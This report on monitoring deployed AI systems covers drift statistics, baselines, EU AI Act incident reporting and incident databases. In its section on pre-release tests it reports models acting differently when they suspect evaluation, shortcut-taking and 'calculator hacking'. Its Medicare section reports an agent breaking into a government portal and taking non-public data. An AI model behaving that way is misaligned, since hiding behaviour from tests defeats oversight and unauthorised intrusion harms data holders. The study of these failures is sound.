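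The chart judges each month on its own, so it is slow to reveal a small, lasting rise. A *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward from month to month:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of misses in month t. The reference value k usually lies halfway between the acceptable level and the level worth catching. If the hospitals accept 20 misses and want to catch a rise to 24 (12%), k is 22. The sum S never falls below zero, so a run of good months can't hide a later rise in misses. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, h.

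Suppose the monthly misses are 21, 25, 19, 26, 24 and 27. The sum is then 0, 3, 0, 4, 6 and 11. With h set at 8, the alarm goes off in the sixth month, although no month came near the control chart's limit of 33.

A lower h gives earlier warnings and more false ones. The figures below come from a standard approximation for this example.

| Method | Average time between false alarms, if the rate stays at 10% | Average delay in catching a rise to 12% |
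|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 8 | 2½ years | 4 to 5 months |
| CUSUM, h = 17 | About 20 years | About 9 months |
| Control chart, upper limit 33 | Almost 30 years | Over 2 years |

At 12% the program misses four more clots a month than before, so about 36 additional misses would occur before the alarm with the higher CUSUM limit, against about 18 with the lower one. An investigation every two and a half years seems worthwhile to avoid about 18 misses. The control chart is still worth keeping because it is easier to read and detects a sudden jump just as quickly.

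False alarms become more likely as a provider watches more indicators. If it tests 20 independent indicators each month at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is 64%. Staff who receive false alarms most months will soon ignore them. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical procedures that limit false alarms across all the tests. It also helps to track fewer indicators and to tie each one to a decision that somebody would take.

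### How many cases it takes

For a single test at a fixed date, the number of cases needed is approximately

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ is the rate the test should detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% statistical power, meaning that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. For a rise in the missed-case rate from 10% to 12%, n is about 1,850.

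The 1,850 includes only patients who had a clot, because they are the only patients in whom the program could miss one. The hospital group would need just over nine months to reach that number. A single hospital with 20 such patients a month would need nearly eight years, and would probably have replaced the program by then.

The formula also treats the 10% baseline as known. If that figure comes from a test on a limited number of patients, the hospitals need about 3,850 cases before the change and as many after it. Larger changes can be detected with far fewer cases, and about 320 are enough for a rise from 10% to 15%.

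Many real audits are far smaller. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports two audits of a lung-clot program in use at a hospital. The program found 84.6% of the clots in the first audit and 90.9% in the second, which the study describes as an improvement. But the program had processed only 46 scans in the first audit and 40 in the second. Even if every scan had shown a clot, chance could easily explain the difference, and a decline of the same size would have been just as hard to establish.

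Detecting a change within a subgroup takes even more data. If a subgroup makes up 5% of the clot patients, detecting a rise from 10% to 12% within it takes about 37,000 clot patients overall, or more than 15 years of data from the hospital group. Few providers can keep a promise to monitor every subgroup for changes this small.

A large change within a small group is easier to detect by testing that group separately. Suppose the missed-case rate triples, from 10% to 30%, in a group that makes up 5% of clot patients, and stays the same for everyone else. The overall rate rises by only one point, to 11%. A provider that looks only at the overall rate would need about 7,200 cases to detect that, which could take years. It could find the problem in three months by testing the group itself, which needs roughly 30 of its members, the number expected among about 600 clot patients. Yet *Emerging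 algorithmic bias*, a study of how fairness changes over time in models that predict surgical complications, describes current practice as maintaining one common model for the whole patient population.

When a sample contains no failures, its size determines how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. So if the benefits agency's auditors read 100 files and find no payment stopped on the score alone, the true share could still be as high as 3%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, they would have to read 3,000 files without finding a case.

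### Baselines that move

Even with plenty of data, a monitoring system can miss a slow decline if it compares each month only with the one before. Suppose an error rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, and the alarm goes off only if the rate rises by at least one percentage point in a month. After three years the error rate is 13.6%, and the alarm has never gone off.

The same one-point alarm would go off after ten months if it used a fixed baseline of 10%. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would also catch this change, because the gap is 1.2 points. But it would miss a rise of 0.08 points a month, which adds up to almost three points over the same three years.

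A fixed baseline has its own drawbacks. It becomes outdated as the caseload changes. If the hospitals begin to scan patients with smaller, harder-to-see clots, the program will miss more clots even though it hasn't changed, and the alarm will go off every month until someone turns it off. Definitions also change, so a result counted as an error in 2031 may not have been counted as one in 2028. If the baseline comes from an unusually good first quarter, normal performance in later quarters will look like a decline.

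The provider can adjust for the mix of cases, for instance by tracking small and large clots separately. When a new baseline is unavoidable, a named person should approve it and record the reason, and the old baseline should stay on the chart. Otherwise a series of reasonable resets can hide a decline as completely as a monthly comparison does.

### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

Published accounts of monitoring in daily use are rare. One of the most detailed, *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), describes 17 image-analysis programs that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, built itself. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Since 2024 the clinic's team has tracked how often each program runs, how often it fails and what images it receives, and has reviewed each program annually. The team sets control limits for run counts using data from before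 the current calendar year, and limits for image settings and patient characteristics using the data on which it developed the program.

The simplest indicator, the weekly number of runs, revealed that two programs had stopped running. One maps nerve fibres in the brain and had stopped receiving scans because the description attached to them had changed. The other outlines the prostate for radiation treatment and had been cut off by a change in the clinic's technical systems. An accuracy test would have missed both failures because there were no new results to test. Before the monitoring began, radiologists often discovered such gaps while waiting for results.

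A sudden peak in the use of a third program, which measures body composition, came from one new user who wanted the results of a kidney stone program and had been responding to the wrong entries in the list. The mistake mattered because a response allows results to enter the patient's record. The team then changed its training material.

Another case shows how an average can hide a trend. A program that outlines arteries in the neck and brain began to fail on some scans, producing no output. Its monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. Staff reported individual failures, but each looked different. Only the annual review connected them to a new type of CT scanner, and then, more precisely, to the large images and thin slices that the new scanners often produced. When the program failed, specialists had to outline the arteries by hand, and the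 median turnaround time rose from 19 minutes to 44. The team stopped sending it images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres, and began developing a new model.

The evidence is limited because the team that built the programs also wrote the account, which has no comparison group. The problems it traces are mostly missing output and misuse, and a person still had to notice when an output looked normal but was wrong. The study is good evidence for monitoring run counts and failures, which takes little effort, but it doesn't show whether the same team would have noticed a two-point rise in missed findings.

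### When the system changes the outcomes

A warning system can look less accurate than it is when people act on its warnings. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes two children's emergency departments where an alert prompts clinicians to meet at once about possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose such a system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment, and early treatment prevents this in 30 of them. The records then show ten seriously ill patients among 100 alerts, so the system seems to have been right 10% of the time instead of 40%. If staff respond faster the next year and prevent more serious illness, the system will seem to have got worse.

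Retraining on these records adds to the damage. The new version would learn that patients with the warning signs usually recover, but not that they recover because someone treats them. It might then stop flagging them. This is a good reason to look for the cause of a change before retraining, as *High Time for Pathology AI* advises.

Human decisions can also make a system look better than it is. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, using nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They left out alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened, because those alerts add no new information. The model then ranked patients correctly by risk 63% of the time, against the 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction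 model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). Guessing would achieve 50%. The result shows that a vendor's figure can be a poor baseline for a particular hospital, though it concerns an old version and does not show that the model declined. Researchers at Northwell Health later reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, and wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated the tools' real-world performance before, according to TechTarget.

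In the benefits agency, the investigators cause the feedback. If they search flagged files harder than others, they will find more irregularities there, and the score will seem more accurate. This is another reason to hide from them which files come from the random sample.

The problem is worse when the system replaces the person whose judgement it was compared with. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses programs in the United Kingdom that could sign off normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals normally check quality by looking for discrepancies between readings, which they cannot do when no radiologist reads the image. As with cleared benefit claims, radiologists can fill the gap by reading a random sample of the images that the program has called normal.

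Withholding some warnings at random would give the clearest measure of a system's effect, but few hospitals could justify this for sepsis. They can instead run a new version silently for a few weeks, recording its warnings without showing them to staff. The records will still reflect patients' usual treatment, but not treatment prompted by the new version. Logging the time of each alert and each treatment also lets reviewers tell which came first.

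### Tests before release as a baseline

The baseline in a monitoring plan often comes from tests before release. For a conventional fraud score, the main danger is that the test files don't resemble real claims. Systems that run on language models have a further problem, because these models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and some then behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute's December report on its pre-release testing, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

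The direction of the error is hard to predict. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the behaviour of six models in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. A model can evidently fail a test because it misidentifies what the test measures.

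A small experiment on the forum LessWrong points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single artificial task, but a difference as large as Fable 5.2's would make a test result useless as a baseline.

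A test error rate that is higher or lower than the real one can mislead a monitoring team. Suppose an assistant that drafts letters for the benefits agency makes mistakes in 15% of test cases but 10% of real ones at launch. If the real rate later rises to 14%, the report will still show the assistant doing better than it did in testing. If the assistant instead did better in testing than in real use, the team would see what looks like a sudden decline in the first week and look for a change that never happened.

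Real conversations provide a better baseline. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The new models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in these replies as in real use. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

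The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst prediction was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not fully reproduce the conditions of real use, such as the tools available to the model. That may be fixable, but a provider that based its alarm threshold on the forecast would have had an alarm in the first month.

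The vendor of the letter-drafting assistant could use the same method on a sample of the agency's past cases, if data protection law allows it. It should then measure the error rate again in the first few months of real use, with the same grader, and use that figure as the baseline for detecting decline. This baseline cannot reveal a fault present from the first day, so the agency still needs its staff's error rate from before the launch.

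## Reporting a serious incident

If monitoring shows that a system has already done grave harm, the provider must tell the authorities as well as correct the fault. Article 73 of the AI Act sets the deadlines. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health
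- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption
- someone breaches obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- property or the environment suffers serious harm

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published only a draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), that September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The thresholds and examples below come from the draft, so they may change.

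### Deadlines and when they start

| Type of serious incident | When the provider must report | Latest date, counted from awareness |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Immediately after it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days |
| Death of a person | Immediately after it establishes or suspects a causal link | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Immediately | 2 days |

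The last column gives the latest a provider may report. A provider that finds a probable link on the third day must report then rather than wait until the fifteenth.

The wording leaves some doubt about whose awareness starts the reporting period. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of Article 73, the period runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The draft guidance does not settle this, because its main passage on deadlines names only the provider, while its passage on infrastructure counts the two days from when the "provider/deployer" became aware. The reference to the deployer may apply only where the deployer has to report in the provider's place. It could also mean that the provider's time starts when the deployer notices the harm, even if the deployer has told nobody. The first reading is more natural, since a company cannot report what it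 does not know. A cautious provider would still count from the date the deployer became aware, and a contract requiring the deployer to notify the provider the same day would keep the two dates close.

A provider that lacks some of the facts may send an incomplete report and complete it later. For example, an electricity company may not know within two days whether the damage to its network is irreversible. The draft tells providers to send an initial report in that situation.

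A *widespread infringement* is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across borders. One form is a company using the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. In the Commission's reading, the infringement must also qualify as a serious incident, so its geographical spread shortens the reporting deadline but does not make a minor breach reportable.

### Indirect causes and thresholds

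Under the draft, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause of harm if the harm would probably not have occurred in the same form without it. The cause can be indirect, as when a program misreads a scan and the physician who relies on it chooses the wrong treatment. By the same reasoning, the causal link remains when a caseworker stops a payment because of a high fraud score.

The Commission would exclude harm that results from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. Caseworkers who come to treat a high score as proof are making a foreseeable mistake, so the resulting harm would count. Harm caused by a caseworker typing in another claimant's identity number probably falls outside the reporting duty.

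Serious harm to health includes any condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay. A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for instance, it destroys civil registry records that nobody can reconstruct. To count as serious, property damage must prevent the property's intended use and should exceed 5% of its purchase price.

The threshold for fundamental rights is the most open to dispute. Article 3(49) includes the word "serious" in its other three points but not in the one on fundamental rights. The Commission nevertheless argues that, because Article 73 concerns serious incidents, a breach should be reportable only if it interferes significantly with rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. Freshfields concludes in *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) that providers need not report one-off or minor breaches.

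That conclusion is more likely to hold for minor breaches than for one-off ones. If a system caused an agency to cut off one family's benefits unlawfully for a year, the breach would be grave but not large in scale. A court could hold that the Act's plain words cover it.

### Preserving evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include updating the software involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

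The Act requires notice here but not permission, so a vendor can still repair a harmful system quickly. The vendor should keep a working copy of the old version, because otherwise nobody can rerun the affected cases on it. A system that retrains itself every night could destroy evidence without anyone deciding to, which is a reason to switch off retraining first.

### What deployers and authorities must do

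A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and must notify the Commission immediately whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. Under Article 77, these bodies can obtain documents through the authority and, if the documents do not settle the matter, ask it to organise technical tests. Under the Omnibus, providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to the AI Office instead.

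Under Article 79, an authority can force a correction without an incident report. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the procedure starts when the authority has sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A complaint, which anyone may submit under Article 85, could supply that reason.

The authority then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority must require the responsible company or agency to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. The authority sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days and may be shorter under product law.

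If the responsible party does not act adequately in that time, the authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. Under Article 82, the authority can also require measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

### Sectors with their own reporting rules

Some providers of Annex III systems already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, so Article 73(9) of the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft applies this limit to energy and water systems, among others, because operators in those sectors must report disruptions under the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and a parallel directive on critical entities. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final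 report within a month of that notification. Financial companies report major computer failures under a separate regulation, DORA.

The two kinds of report can concern the same event. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system that rations electricity uses a stand-in for household income and systematically cuts off poor districts. The disruption belongs in the sectoral report and the discrimination in the AI Act report. Freshfields notes that the Commission's reporting template has a field for parallel reports, so that authorities can connect them.

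Even under this reduced duty, the vendor of the benefit fraud score would have to report ethnic discrimination under the AI Act. NIS2 also covers central government bodies, so the benefits agency may have to report a computer failure under that directive. Makers of lifts and toys do not get this reduction and may have to report the same incident under both sets of rules.

### A worked timeline for the fraud score

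Suppose the fraud score first went on sale in January 2028, so the high-risk rules apply in full. On 5 June, the agency does its quarterly check of how often the score flags people in each ethnic group, using personal data under the exception in Article 4a. It counts only claimants with no known fraud. The score flagged 240 of 4,000 people in one minority, or 6%, and 1,920 of 96,000 others, or 2%. At the others' rate, it would have flagged only 80 people in the minority. The gap of four percentage points is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and it exceeds the three-point alarm threshold in the monitoring plan.

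| Day | Date in 2028 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 5 June | The agency finds the gap, stops using the score and saves the logs. |
| 1 | Tuesday 6 June | The agency informs the vendor and then the market surveillance authority. |
| 2 | Wednesday 7 June | The vendor replies, switches off retraining and asks its other customers to make the same comparison. If it had not replied, the agency would have had to take over the reporting. |
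| 4 | Friday 9 June | On a copy of the system, the vendor reruns saved cases without one input, the number of past addresses. Most of the gap disappears, so a causal link is reasonably likely. The vendor sends an initial report that day. |
| 7 | Monday 12 June | The vendor informs the authority that it will remove the input, then does so and keeps the old version. |
| 11 | Friday 16 June | The authority's seven days for taking measures end. It has already informed the equality body and the Commission. |
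| 15 | Tuesday 20 June | The vendor's outer limit would have ended today if the agency's discovery started the clock. |
| 39 | Friday 14 July | The authority completes an Article 79 evaluation. It finds that the vendor's bias checks still do not meet Article 10 and orders a correction. |
| 60 | Friday 4 August | The longest period the authority could allow, 15 working days, ends. |

The deadline would be shorter if customers in two other member states found the same gap. The vendor might then have to report a widespread infringement within two days of learning about it.

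Deciding whether the gap is an infringement at all is harder than working out the dates. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, which covers social protection, a neutral practice discriminates indirectly if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A six-week payment freeze is a serious disadvantage, while a check of existing records that the claimant never notices may be a slight one. If the agency could catch almost as much fraud without the address input to the score, it will struggle to show that using the address was necessary.

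A court might take years to decide whether an infringement occurred, but the vendor has at most 15 days to report it. The vendor should therefore report once an infringement is reasonably likely, state the figures and say which legal questions remain open. If it waited for a judgment, its report would come too late to serve as an early warning.

The Commission does not give a number for "on a large scale". The 160 additional people flagged are a tiny share of the agency's claimants, but the score flagged one in 17 people in the minority and would probably do so again next quarter. The draft's examples describe systematic exclusion without counting victims, so this case probably qualifies.

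The Commission describes an "incident" as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as the technical documentation states. The fraud score's gap has grown from one point in testing to four, which is a deviation. But a vendor that had documented a four-point gap before launch could argue that nothing had deviated. That argument should fail, because otherwise a provider could avoid reporting discrimination by documenting it before launch. The final guidance could state this explicitly.

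The vendor might also claim that it became aware of the incident only on 9 June, when it found the probable cause. This is unconvincing because the Act treats awareness of an incident separately from evidence of its cause. A vendor that received the same figures in March, in a data file nobody opened, is harder to judge. The draft does not address whether a company is aware of information it holds but has not read. An authority could reply that Article 72 already required the vendor to analyse the file.

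### The Medicare breach

A case outside the Act shows how long reporting can take even after a clear event. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

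OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

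Article 73 would not have applied to this breach even in Europe, because the agent was not a high-risk system on the market. OpenAI also found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so the harm might not have met any threshold in Article 3(49). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

A similar deadline would have shortened part of the delay. Fifteen days from 12 August would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. A designated authority would also have been a better recipient than a public inbox. But a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI's review found the breach.

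### Harm without a reportable incident

The Medicare breach involved one agent and one portal, and investigators could date it to within about an hour. Article 73 works best for this kind of harm because a report requires an event, a causal link to a particular system and harm above a threshold. All three may be missing when an institution declines slowly.

In the earlier example, benefit appeals dwindle over ten years although every AI tool passes its checks. The appeal system doesn't fail on any particular day. Removing any one tool might barely slow the decline, so the Commission's causation test would be very hard to meet for that tool. A weaker appeal system is also not in itself one of the harms in Article 3(49), although some of the people who gave up appealing may have suffered a breach of their rights.

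The draft lists the functioning of democratic institutions among the collective interests that a widespread infringement can harm. But the infringement must already be a serious incident, so including democratic institutions means some reports are due sooner but does not make institutional decline reportable. Article 82 also refers to "other aspects of public interest protection". An authority could use it against a system that complies with the Act, but only after an Article 79 evaluation, which starts from a suspected risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in one system.

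In its draft, the Commission quotes a broader definition of an AI incident from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. This definition covers a "series of events", "one or more AI systems" and harm to communities, so it would fit the decline in appeals better. Someone would still have to notice the series and show that AI contributed to it.

In response to calls for a lower threshold, the Commission argues that authorities would receive a flow of reports that require no action. This argument is strong for individual errors. If 1,200 of an agency's 2,000 flags each year were wrong and every error were reportable, the authority would receive 1,200 cases from a single customer. It would have to take measures within seven days and notify the Commission for each one, and staff could easily overlook the few urgent cases.

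The argument is weaker against periodic summaries. A vendor could send the authority its error rates every quarter, without a seven-day deadline, and the authority could then see a problem before it became large. The summaries would also give the authority more material for finding patterns across many reports. But each summary would still describe one system, and the vendor of the fraud score cannot count the people who no longer appeal.

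## Finding patterns across many incident reports

A provider usually hears only about incidents involving its own system, but an authority that collects reports from many providers can notice faults that several systems share. Suppose six vendors sell eligibility software to benefits agencies, and each hears that its software wrongly refused three people because it could not match their names to the population register. Three cases look like bad luck to each vendor. With all 18 reports, the authority may find that all six vendors license the same name-matching component, and that it often fails on names transliterated from Arabic.

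The authority can make this connection only if the reports reach one place and name the component. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports under the AI Act go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish them. The Commission would be the natural body to pool them, because national authorities must notify it. But the infrastructure for collecting, analysing and sharing such reports at scale does not yet exist, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), although drug regulators have had similar systems for decades.

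### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators receive many reports of suspected side effects, but the reports don't show how many people took each drug without trouble. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, worked around this by comparing shares of reports. Applied to AI, the ratio divides the share of one system's reports that concern a particular harm by the same share for all other systems:

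PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

| | Wrongful refusal | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | a = 20 | b = 80 | 100 |
| All other systems | c = 200 | d = 3,800 | 4,000 |

Wrongful refusals make up 0.20 of the reports on system X and 0.05 of the reports on other systems, a ratio of 0.20/0.05 = 4. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

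The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses this ratio in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions, and calls a high result a "signal of disproportionate reporting". In one EMA study, a signal required at least three reports and a confidence interval entirely above 1. System X easily meets both requirements. A system with three refusals among 15 reports would also have a ratio of 4 and meet them, but its interval would be wide, from 1.4 to 11. An authority that compared 200 systems on 30 kinds of harm could get about 150 false signals by chance, if each comparison had enough reports.

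A ratio of 4 is a good reason to read the 20 reports and ask the vendor for its logs. It does not mean that system X wrongly refuses people four times as often as other systems, because the 20 refusals could come from 2,000 decisions or 20 million. It also does not show that the software caused the refusals.

The result also depends on the comparison group. If system X decides benefit claims and most of the other reports concern scanners and chatbots, refusals will stand out. Suppose 190 of the 200 other refusals come from 900 reports on benefit and credit systems. Refusals then make up 21% of the reports in that group, and system X's ratio against the group is only 0.95. Drug data contain similar false leads. Of the 481 signals that Evans and colleagues found in British reports from 1996 to 1998, 70% were known side effects and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease. The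 other 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation, which is a good yield for such a simple calculation.

The ratio can miss a fault that all systems share. If refusals rose to 20% of the reports on every system, each system's ratio would be 1. To find the name-matching fault, the authority would have to group reports by component or compare this year's share of refusals with last year's.

### Why report counts mislead

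Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors that a raw count mixes together. In simplified form:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

The authority knows only the number of reports. If reports on a system double in a year while its use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third, provided people report the same share of harms as before. If use stayed the same but a newspaper article about the system prompted more people to report, harm may not have changed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate trends in use and harm separately. They call a problem "escalating" when both use and harm per use are growing, and "mitigating" when use grows but harm per use falls. They do not classify a problem when even experts cannot narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100.

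Under-reporting is severe even in medicine. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed studies that searched intensively for side effects and found that a median of 94% of the reactions had never reached the reporting system. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still describes under-reporting as a major limitation.

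No comparable estimate exists for AI, but there are reasons to expect similar or worse gaps. A claimant rarely knows which vendor's software scored the claim, whereas a patient can read a drug's name on the packet. Companies know more, but a written record of harm can be used against them in court, which McGregor considers the main reason they don't share incidents. He advises governments to start by collecting security incidents because sharing those is less contentious.

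If people failed to report 94% of every kind of harm from every system, the ratio would stay roughly the same, because all four numbers in the table would shrink by the same proportion. The ratio becomes misleading when reporting is uneven. Each change below affects only the reports on system X, whose behaviour stays the same.

| What happens to the reports on system X | Refusals among all reports on X | Ratio |
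|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 of 100 | 4 |
| Claimants don't know that software was involved and report only a quarter as many refusals | 5 of 85 | 1.2 |
| News of a data leak prompts 300 reports about privacy | 20 of 400 | 1 |
| Staff record eight of the refusals as "discrimination" | 12 of 100 | 2.4 |

Publicity can also distort multi-year trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from the news. Growing interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger.

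Even careful readers classify the same incident differently. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children and checked how well two coders agreed on a sample of 150. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the coders scored 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

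A standard form would make incident reports easier to combine, although it could not make people submit them. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) proposes one for use across countries. The OECD narrowed 88 possible criteria to 29, of which seven are mandatory.

### Reports on AI medical devices

Medical devices offer the best test so far, because US law already requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies bacteria and a home blood-sugar meter, account for 594 of them, or 63%. In the paper's table, the four most-reported product types account for 82% of reports, so the claim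 in its text that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% cannot be right.

The number of reports was a poor guide to danger. Many of the 275 reports on the blood-sugar meter described user mistakes, such as using expired test strips, and Babic and colleagues suggest its maker may simply have reported diligently. A platform for remotely monitoring heart patients had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts.

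The reports also left out basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had made the report. Two reports recorded a death, but neither description suggested that the device had caused it.

Some faults could not appear in such a database even if every report were complete. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The program is badly wrong, but no single case proves it, because one in five patients with that score would be healthy even if the program were accurate. Babic and colleagues recommend that manufacturers also send regular updates on performance and on changes in how hospitals use a device.

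Pooling reports from several sources can still miss many faulty devices. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) combined the American reports with manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Of 903 AI devices, 826 appeared in neither source, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled.

Manufacturers recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, compared with 2.7% of those that appeared in neither. This doesn't prove that the sources gave early warning, because a safety notice may have announced the recall itself. The data also needed cleaning, since only 179 of the 909 matching European notices remained after Ren and colleagues removed duplicates and notices about accessories.

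### Public incident databases in 2026

Anyone looking for patterns across AI systems in general has to rely largely on databases built from news reports. The largest, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, is still labelled "Beta". It had about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, about 2,500 more than the OECD counted in mid-September.

The monitor selects its entries automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles into events, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day. An event counts as an incident if AI led to actual harm and as a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. The software adds new articles to an entry for four days and is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event, so a long scandal could count several times. The OECD does not verify the news reports,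 and it is still developing a way for the public to submit incidents.

A warning alone can count as a hazard. On 2 December 2026, for example, the monitor added Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction. The total therefore measures how much the media discuss AI risks as well as how much harm occurs.

The AI Incident Database is much smaller. The public can submit incidents, and people edit the database by hand. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes its budget as tight. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to a summary of Stanford University's AI Index on the website Shadow AI Watch. Counts for past years can still change because the editors keep adding older cases (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

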